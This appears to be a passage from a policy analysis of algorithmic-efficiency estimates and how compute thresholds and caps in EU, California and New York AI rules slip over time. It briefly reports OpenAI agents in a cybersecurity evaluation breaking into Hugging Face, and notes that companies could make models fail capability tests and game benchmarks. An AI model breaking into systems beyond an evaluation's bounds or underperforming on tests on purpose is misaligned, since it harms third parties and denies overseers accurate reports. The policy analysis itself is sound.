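The newest estimate, about 2.5x a year with a range of roughly 1.5x to 7.5x, is lower than most. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI. Tadepalli examines whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. That depends on how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, so the calculation starts from an estimate that inference efficiency improves about 3.2x a year. Pooling this with three estimates of training efficiency lowers the figure to 2.5x. All four estimates come from earlier research, so the result isn't new evidence that progress in training has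 slowed.

Several other estimates are also near 3x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got about 3.5x a year from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). These figures describe different things, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Pretraining error, the cost of running a model and success at software tasks could easily improve at different rates.

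### Why the estimates differ

The most important distinction is between frontier progress and catch-up progress. In frontier progress, developers use better algorithms to produce capabilities that no earlier model had. In catch-up progress, developers try to match an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

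Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) show in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that estimates of efficiency gains can differ widely. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of that period and the last, or roughly 3.5x a year.

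The smallest amount of compute that any major developer needed to reach a low score fell much further, by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of about 8,000. Even spread over the full two and a half years of data, those falls are about 5x and 36x a year. The same dataset can therefore support a figure close to the 2024 estimate or one close to Scher's, depending on whether it is used to measure the average improvement or the least compute needed. The 8,000-fold fall needs some caution, since the model that used the least compute, out of hundreds, probably happens to suit the test.

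Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between developers. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of the small developers, but DeepSeek's only 2.3 times more efficiently. Even within one company, efficiency differed about 40-fold between the more and less efficient models, after allowing for release dates. A single multiplier for the whole field leaves out these differences. The most efficient developer matters more for a cap than the average one, because a cap fails as soon as anyone can reach the forbidden capability while staying below it.

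Distillation also affects the results. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Ho's review, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If researchers count only the smaller model's compute, this looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them changed the result only from 6x to 5x, but the study looked at the most capable models, and distillation probably matters more for small ones. Companies often don't disclose whether they used it.

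It is also unclear how much of the efficiency gain comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at 10x a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain so much and suspects that most of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Gundlach gives more credit to how developers use their data. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, which wastes compute, and Gundlach guesses that better text alone would have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2 to 4. The disagreement doesn't matter for a compute cap, which weakens just as much whether developers save operations through better data or better algorithms.

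Most of the estimates also account poorly for post-training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study left it out. Scher's test scores include the gains from post-training, but the compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in the dataset, in which case the error is small. It would be larger for models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in post-training. Ho's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10x on some science and mathematics tests, but one jump isn't enough to estimate how fast post-training improves each year.

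Reasoning models also use more compute when they run. Shah sees this as a reason to discount Scher's result, because the total compute needed to complete a task has fallen less than the compute needed for training. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure overall progress. But a training cap doesn't count the compute used to run a model, so the cap becomes less effective when developers shift work from training to inference, and Scher's higher figure captures that effect.

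The measured rate of improvement also depends on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of difficult mathematics, the shared improvement rose from a factor of 7.5 to 11, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. The index Scher used includes many recent tests of whether models can act as agents and use software tools. Almost no one was training models to do that two years earlier, so older models look worse on this index than they would have on tests from their own time.

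Secrecy about training compute adds another error, and it isn't clear in which direction. Scher had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which might have matched Grok 3 earlier and with less compute. Including it would have made the apparent fall in compute less steep. Shah, however, expects that missing data usually makes progress look slower than it was. Scher's method is also sensitive to mistakes, because it always picks the model with the least compute. An early version gave about 200x a year because Epoch AI's database listed too little compute for a couple of models.

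### Which estimate should a regulator use?

Which rate matters depends on what the cap is meant to achieve. If it is meant to keep a known capability out of reach, the regulator needs the catch-up rate, because at least one model already has the capability and the danger is that someone will reproduce it with less compute than the cap allows. Scher's median of 16x and overall estimate of 20x seem the most useful figures here, and 57x is better treated as a warning of how bad things could be.

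The same applies to a reporting trigger set a hundred times below a cap. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed for a capability that first requires a run at the cap falls below the trigger after 4.2 years. At 20x a year this takes 18 months, and at 60x about 13 months.

The frontier rate is the right one for a cap meant to hold back the frontier, because the cap's effect depends on how much the best model trained at the cap improves each year. The 6x estimate fits this purpose best, and the capability scale behind it measures that improvement more directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data add about 0.3 points a year on this scale when compute is held constant, compared with 0.55 for the most capable models while compute was also growing. On these figures, a fixed cap would cut the pace of frontier progress by a little under half,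 and an advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about one point, would take about three and a half years.

That estimate is uncertain too. The researchers also directly compared successive models trained with similar amounts of compute, and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of 0.4. At the median rate, the same advance would take a little over two and a half years. Both calculations assume that algorithms would improve as quickly under a cap as they did without one.

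A cap that stopped developers from training larger models would probably also slow catch-up progress. In Scher's data, small models could learn from larger ones that kept improving. Under the cap, small models could still learn from existing larger ones, but larger runs would no longer produce more capable models to learn from. It would be unwise to rely on this slowdown for a capability that public models already have, since anyone can keep using those models to train smaller ones.

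An estimate of efficiency gains should count compute the same way as the rule it is applied to. Aguirre's cap counts the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, so an estimate that leaves out that compute would make the cap seem to weaken faster than it does. The European threshold doesn't count the teacher's training, so an estimate for that threshold should include the gains from distillation.

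| Purpose of the limit | Most suitable estimate | Central rate (per year) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a known capability out of reach | Scher, cheapest model to match a score | 16x to 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Hold back the most capable models | Ho, Denain and colleagues, many benchmarks on one scale | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Limit how fast a system can compute while it runs | *The Price of Progress*, price of a fixed score | 3x | 1.5x to 7.5x, from Tadepalli's pooled estimate |

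Regulators who want a single figure for training efficiency could use the best guess in Ho's review, which is 10x a year, counting post-training. Ho gives an 80% chance that the rate is between 2x and 50x, but acknowledges that these numbers are rough. At 2x a year, a fixed cap would allow ten times as much effective compute after 40 months, and at 50x it would do so after seven. The datasets behind all three main methods end in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether progress has sped up since AI systems began doing more of the research.

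## Have the thresholds already in law slipped?

The main AI laws use training-compute thresholds as triggers, set at 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. These numbers don't appear to have changed since lawmakers adopted them. But on December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The two state laws therefore don't cover some of the models they were written to cover.

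### Who can change the numbers

The first such threshold, set by President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, is no longer in force. The order required companies to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both numbers were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to update them regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

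The EU has the most usable power to change its threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under authority the law gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The EU could lower its threshold this way without new legislation, though the Commission seems not to have used the power yet.

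California twice considered a similar power but did not adopt it. The California Legislature's 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of its successor, SB 53, would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. Under the version Newsom signed in 2025, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

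SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Each year the department must assess whether the definition still picks out models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers determine before training whether the law will apply. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the law's purposes.

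The law firm Orrick expected this review to deal with a threshold that was too low. Its *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and growing investment could push more models above 10^26 and bring more developers under the law. The first review now has to consider the opposite problem, that frontier models may fall below the threshold. The review is due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after McCandlish's statement, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature. The department stopped taking public comments at the start of June 2026, six months before the statement.

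Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 became a model for laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature first passed in June 2025 went further by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, even if the new model itself used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Before the governor signed the act that December, the governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

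### The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

McCandlish made the disclosure in posts on the social network X. The fullest account is a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude, and that some of the models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. The same day, Kaplan published the company's record of falling pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

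The figure apparently includes post-training. A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed this in a later post. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, so a count of pretraining alone would have been little help in judging whether the models were below California's threshold.

McCandlish didn't say which models were below 10^26, or give a figure for any of them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, argues that McCandlish's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than that. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. If that is right, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, because it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But the law's main duties, such as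 publishing a report when a model comes out, apply only to models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release the others without a report.

It is also unclear whether McCandlish counted compute spent on other models. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, under Aguirre's rules for the cap in "Keep the Future Human", the compute used to train Mythos 5 would count towards Opus 4.8 and could put its total over 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention training a teacher model.

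Outsiders have difficulty checking how much compute a model took to train. Nesov had earlier estimated, from prices and the likely size of the models, that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. That was at least three times too high if they were among the models McCandlish meant. California wants a definition that outsiders can verify, but compute is hard to verify as long as companies keep their totals secret.

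A single training run is also a small part of a company's computing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You (2026) estimates for the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so that budget could have paid for roughly 140 runs of that size. Much of the money goes on serving customers, but it also pays for experiments that help researchers find better algorithms, and those experiments don't count towards the threshold. McCandlish argued that regulators should look beyond the size of individual runs, to what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

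凤凰网 reports an example from McCandlish in which the threshold may already have mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents only if they involve a frontier model, so the claim would make sense if the agents ran on models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. That would be stronger evidence than the Claude figures because it concerns actual harm. But the report is a second-hand account of a claim about a competitor, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other companies' training data.

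This is unsurprising given how fast algorithms have improved. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order was about five times the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time. If efficiency has improved 3x a year since then, a run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023. At 6x a year, it is equivalent to 2.6 × 10^28. Companies also trained larger models over those three years, which hid some of the slippage because many of the newest models were above the threshold anyway.

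The European threshold has held up better. Most of the Claude models that fall short of 10^26 could still be above 10^25, though McCandlish's phrase "considerably less" allows for exceptions. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so a low compute count doesn't guarantee exemption in Europe as it does in California.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold for the United States. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make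 sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

A tenfold cut is modest compared with the efficiency estimates. Between October 2023 and June 2026, progress of 3x a year would have reduced the compute needed for a fixed capability about 19-fold. A trigger of 10^25 would therefore still have been nearly twice the level needed to match the original in capability.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress contains the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in an October post. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks repeated the objection on November 30. EconoTimes' *David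 Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the threshold was about a hundred times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later undercuts part of this. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a 10^25 threshold is less than a factor of ten below them. A 10^27 threshold meant to cover only the frontier would miss nearly all, and perhaps all, of Anthropic's models.

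Sacks is right that the compute threshold alone would cover small companies, since plenty of startups can afford a run that costs about $7 million. The framework's revenue and spending conditions are meant to exempt them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the bill keeps those conditions, a startup would become subject to the rules only once it was no longer small. That answers most of the objection, though a company with revenue of $500 million could still be much smaller than OpenAI or Google and find the duties more burdensome.

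Anthropic may have a commercial interest in rules that its smaller competitors find expensive. McCandlish in effect replies that the lower threshold would cost Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. Outsiders can't check that comparison. It also compares Anthropic with other large developers, while Sacks was mainly worried about small ones.

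Exempting small companies also creates a risk, because a developer with little revenue could train a dangerous model above 10^25 FLOP without any duties. This becomes more likely as efficiency improves. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) says that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

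Lawmakers could also replace compute thresholds with spending thresholds. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A fixed spending threshold is worse at catching capable models than a fixed number of operations, because better algorithms weaken both, while cheaper chips weaken only the spending threshold.

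If Congress passed Anthropic's draft, the lower federal trigger would largely replace the state ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would override state frontier-AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override them too. Hashim also criticises the draft for not letting the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, which means only Congress could strengthen the rules. Because efficiency improves so fast, a trigger that only Congress could change would probably slip again.

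California may come to depend less on the threshold. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to enact these recommendations.

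### Why triggers are pulled both ways

Heim and Koessler describe opposing pressures on a compute threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. But as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more, a growing number of models cross any fixed threshold. This is a reason to raise it, because many of those models are no longer remarkable and some belong to companies that can't easily afford the paperwork.

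Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate the size of the second effect in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have crossed 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). They expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. The real numbers could be lower, because researchers often have to guess how much compute a company used, and Nesov's guess for Claude was probably too high.

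Even the low end of the forecast is far above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think the EU should monitor. Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold would keep the number steadier. One set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A relative threshold solves the workload problem but doesn't account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. It rises whenever someone uses more training compute than any previous run, even as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. If the largest run so far had used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would now be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt. One company's large but inefficient run could exempt more efficient competitors from their duties.

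Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. To discover new dangers, a regulator mainly needs to see the most capable models, so it can let the threshold rise as long as those models use the most compute. To keep track of a known danger, it needs to lower the threshold as the dangerous capability takes less compute to reach, at least until society has learned to handle the danger. Because these purposes can require moving the threshold in opposite directions, a single number can't serve both well for long.

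In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argues that fixed thresholds are a mistake because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released the year before with more than twenty times as many parameters. By the usual estimate, Llama 3 8B also used only about a fifth as much training compute. Developers can further improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to its training compute.

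Hooker also objected that no model in use at the time had reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order. The order therefore focused on risks predicted to appear at larger scales, though researchers are bad at making such predictions, and did little about models already in use. Hooker prefers thresholds that change with the range of models being released, combined with other measures of risk.

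Defenders of thresholds accept much of this and reply that compute should be used only to decide which models to test. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article that the AI policy publication Transformer ran soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, proposes two stages. Developers would test every model above a certain amount of compute for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would restrict only those that failed. Without the first stage, every new model would need expensive tests, which would hurt startups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release, when it may be too late. Heim and Koessler also defend compute thresholds as an initial filter.

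This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, because the tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches. It is a weaker answer to the problem of efficiency, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Transformer assumes that new dangers will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against that assumption, at least for a filter set at 10^26, because some models that advanced the frontier used less compute than that.

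It is therefore better to set a filter too low than too high, provided that the first round of tests is cheap. Transformer also mentions that some versions of SB 1047 would have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, and calls this provision "a bit of a fudge". The provision deals with efficiency directly, but a developer might have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

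### Why a cap has less of this problem

A cap avoids most of the upward pressure that a trigger faces. As more companies can afford to cross a trigger, regulators have a reason to raise it, because each company adds paperwork about models that may be quite ordinary. The same trend gives regulators a reason to hold a cap firm, because each additional company could build the forbidden model. A company that stays below a simple cap also has no safety reports to file.

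A compute cap is meant to exclude a fixed level of danger, so lowering it to match gains in algorithmic efficiency doesn't forbid any capability that was previously allowed. Suppose efficiency improves 6x in a year and a government cuts its cap from 10^27 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that trained a model just under the old cap can train an equally capable one just under the new cap. It loses only the extra capability that better algorithms would have given it under the old cap, which the cap is meant to prevent.

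That holds only for developers whose algorithms have kept up. Because efficiency varies so widely, a cap that follows the most efficient developer will leave others unable to match the models they trained legally the year before. Specialised models, such as medical ones, may also improve more slowly than the general models for which officials set the cap. A government could exempt them or accept losing some harmless models. The MIRI draft would make exemptions by authorising individual runs above its limit.

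## What rule could lower a cap at the right speed?

To keep a cap's original meaning, a government has to divide it each year by that year's efficiency multiplier. Nobody knows next year's multiplier, and researchers disagree widely about last year's, so the rule has to work reasonably well even when the estimate is wrong.

Lawmakers have four main options, which differ in what officials must measure and who can hold them up.

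| Rule for lowering the cap | What officials must measure | Who can dispute it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decline written into law | Only training compute | Legislators, by amending the law | The assumed rate is wrong and the error compounds |
| Periodic review by an agency | The current efficiency multiplier | Companies and governments, at every review | The cap loosens between reviews, or a review stalls |
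| A cap stated in effective compute | How efficient each developer's methods are | The developer, for every training run | The regulator can't check the developer's figure |
| A cut when a model below the cap shows a specified capability | What models below the cap can do | The developer, and anyone who doubts the test | The warning comes too late, or a test misses the capability |

### A decline written into law

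Suppose lawmakers set a cap of 10^27 FLOP and divide it by three every year. Regulators would only have to count operations, and a company could work out the cap for any future year in advance. But if lawmakers assume a rate of *a* and the true rate is *g*, the error compounds:

**effective compute permitted after t years = C × (g / a)^t**

If they assume 3x and the true rate is 6x, for example, the permitted effective compute doubles every year. The table gives the error after three years for this and other combinations.

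| | True rate 3x | True rate 6x | True rate 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law assumes 3x** | Correct | 8 times too high | 37 times too high |
| **Law assumes 6x** | 8 times too low | Correct | 4.6 times too high |
| **Law assumes 10x** | 37 times too low | 4.6 times too low | Correct |

Even a badly wrong schedule for lowering the cap is much better than none. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale, eight times as much compute is worth about a third of the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If a law lowered the cap to match efficiency gains of 3x a year when the true rate was 6x, developers under the cap would need about nine years to make an advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with three and a half years if the cap stayed fixed.

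If the law overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress, it will forbid models no more capable than those lawmakers meant to keep legal. Suppose the law assumes 6x a year and the true rate is 3x. After three years the cap falls to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when 3.7 × 10^25 would have been low enough. Lawmakers who can't decide between 3x and 6x could choose 4.2x, which keeps the cap within a factor of three of the right level after three years, whichever rate is true. People who want a cap because they fear an irreversible disaster would probably prefer the higher rate, since a government can raise a cap that turns out too low.

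The true rate may also change after the law passes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the search for better algorithms as intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early, and notes that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. If AI doubled the pace of research, each year would bring two years of 3x gains, or 9x. A cap that fell 3x a year would then become three times looser every year, just when its supporters would most want it to hold.

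### Periodic review by an agency

An agency that measures efficiency again at each review can correct old errors, but the cap becomes looser between reviews. If efficiency improves 6x a year, a cap that is right on the day of an annual review is six times too loose just before the next one. More frequent reviews make this gap much smaller.

| Time between reviews | At 3x a year | At 6x a year | At 16x a year |
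|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 27 times too loose | 216 times | 4,096 times |
| One year | 3 times | 6 times | 16 times |
| Six months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |

The agency could instead set the cap at the level appropriate for the end of the period. The cap would never be too loose, but on the first day it would be six times too low and would forbid models that were meant to stay legal. Lowering the cap steadily avoids most of this error. The agency could choose a rate at each review and lower the cap monthly until the next. Cutting it by 14% a month lowers it sixfold over a year. If the agency chose 6x and the true rate was 10x, the cap would be only 1.7 times too high at the next review a year later.

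Delays make the problem worse if the agency relies on old data without forecasting. Suppose its estimate describes methods from six months before the review, and the new cap takes effect three months after the review, the minimum for a change to the European threshold. Just before the following year's cut took effect, the estimate would be 21 months out of date. If efficiency improved 6x a year, the cap would then be 23 times too loose.

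Companies could also contest the estimate. A company could cite 4x a year and a safety group 20x from the same study, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, depending on which Meta models each chose to rely on. After one year, the 4x rate would lower a cap of 10^27 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^26, and the 20x rate would lower it to 5 × 10^25.

Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for California's working group on frontier AI, suggest that lawmakers make updates work by naming a capable body to do the updating, giving it the information and expertise it needs, requiring periodic reviews and writing the law's purpose into the text. Stating the purpose would especially help with a cap. If the law named the capability the cap was meant to exclude, the agency would know which estimate to use, and a company challenging the new number would have to argue about that capability.

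None of this guarantees that the agency will act. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, an agency that missed one annual review would leave the cap 36 times too loose by the next one.

### A cap stated in effective compute

A government could write efficiency into the cap, for example by allowing 10^27 FLOP as measured with the methods of January 2027. Each developer's limit would fall in proportion to its efficiency, so one whose methods were twice as efficient as those could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The number in the law would never need to change. Developers with less efficient methods could use more compute to match the leaders, which they couldn't do if a single FLOP cap were lowered to match the most efficient company's methods.

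AI companies have tried something similar in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which the company estimated would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

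Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in effective compute. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that the company would get by training a baseline model with K times as much compute. In a provision that came close to a cap, the company would pause training of any other model that reached the same effective compute as a model needing stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide.

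All three companies have since dropped effective compute as a trigger for testing. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any AI agent that is substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use it. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for laws that use compute thresholds. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they are materially more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model.

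The 2025 policy suggests why effective compute was hard to use. Anthropic called the metric an open research question and planned to track it only during pretraining. The company had no way to convert post-training improvements into effective compute, so it counted those in months instead. As developers came to rely more on post-training, the metric would have missed a growing share of progress.

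A regulator would have more trouble than the companies did. Heim and Koessler point out that nobody has agreed on which measure of performance to use, when in a model's development to take it, or which prompting techniques to allow. Prediction error is easy to measure and improves smoothly with compute, but is a weaker guide to what a model can do in practice. Benchmarks are closer to practical ability, but scores can jump suddenly and developers can game them. The regulator couldn't know the result before training, and might need access to trade secrets to check it. Publishing the result could show competitors how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Heim and Koessler hope that researchers will develop a standard measure, a "GDP per capita" for AI, but for now they think effective compute is best suited to use inside companies.

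Checking a figure near the cap would be especially difficult. To confirm that a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP matched a run of 10^27 FLOP that used the reference methods, the regulator would have to carry out the larger run, at a cost of about $700 million on Heim and Koessler's assumptions. Extrapolating from smaller runs instead would understate the gain from any method that helps large models most. Developers would also have a reason to make their methods look inefficient, because they could then use more compute.

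A reporting trigger could account for efficiency in a less exact way. Suppose regulators decide that a model is risky enough to report if it is as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP using standard methods. A company would report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any equally capable model trained with less. This was one suggestion for repairing the trigger in Biden's 2023 executive order. Regulators would have to agree on the standard method, predict how much compute it needed for each level of capability, and revise the baseline as better methods spread.

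One objection is that complicated rules are harder to enforce, and that a simple number is enough for a reporting rule, which only has to cover the most powerful models at any given time. This was more convincing in 2023, before Anthropic trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A simple number now works only if it is low enough or someone keeps lowering it. Another objection is that adjusting for efficiency wouldn't be enough to sustain a long pause, because capabilities would keep advancing, though more slowly, unless governments also restricted AI chip production. That seems right for a cap too, because it would eventually have to fall to the size of runs that developers could hide.

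### A cut triggered by a capability

The remaining option is to tie the cap to a capability named in law, which doesn't require an estimate of efficiency. If a model trained below the cap showed that capability, the cap would fall to a set fraction of that model's training compute. Capability is closer than compute to what supporters of a cap want to control. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, and use compute because it is an available proxy.

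Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP passes the test, and the law sets the new cap at half that model's compute, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, developers could reach the same capability under the new cap in less than five months, so regulators would have to keep testing models and lowering the cap.

If the named capability is itself dangerous, the rule lowers the cap only after someone has built a dangerous model, so the test has to detect an earlier warning sign. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind planned tests that a model would pass while it was still at least a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. If efficiency improves 6x a year, that buffer would last a year for a model already at the cap. But the model in the example is below the cap, so a developer could legally use 2.5 times as much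 compute, which would leave a factor of only 2.4, or about six months of progress. Another invention like the transformer, with its roughly sevenfold saving, could use up the whole buffer at once.

It is also hard to know whether a test provides such a buffer. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer. After a year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal at the time, but expected it might need better predictions later.

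A developer whose model passed could argue that the test was a poor guide to real danger. A failed test would be even less reliable. OpenAI treats the results of any one attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques. Companies would also have a motive to make their models fail, since a pass would reduce the compute they could use. Independent testers would help, but the result could still depend on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

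### What happens to models that were legal when trained?

Every cut leaves some existing models above the new cap. Suppose a company trained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap was 10^27. A year later, efficiency has improved sixfold and the cap has fallen to 1.7 × 10^26. The old model used more than five times the new limit, but any developer with the latest methods can now legally match it with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cut only offsets better algorithms, there is little safety reason to stop the company from keeping or running the old model.

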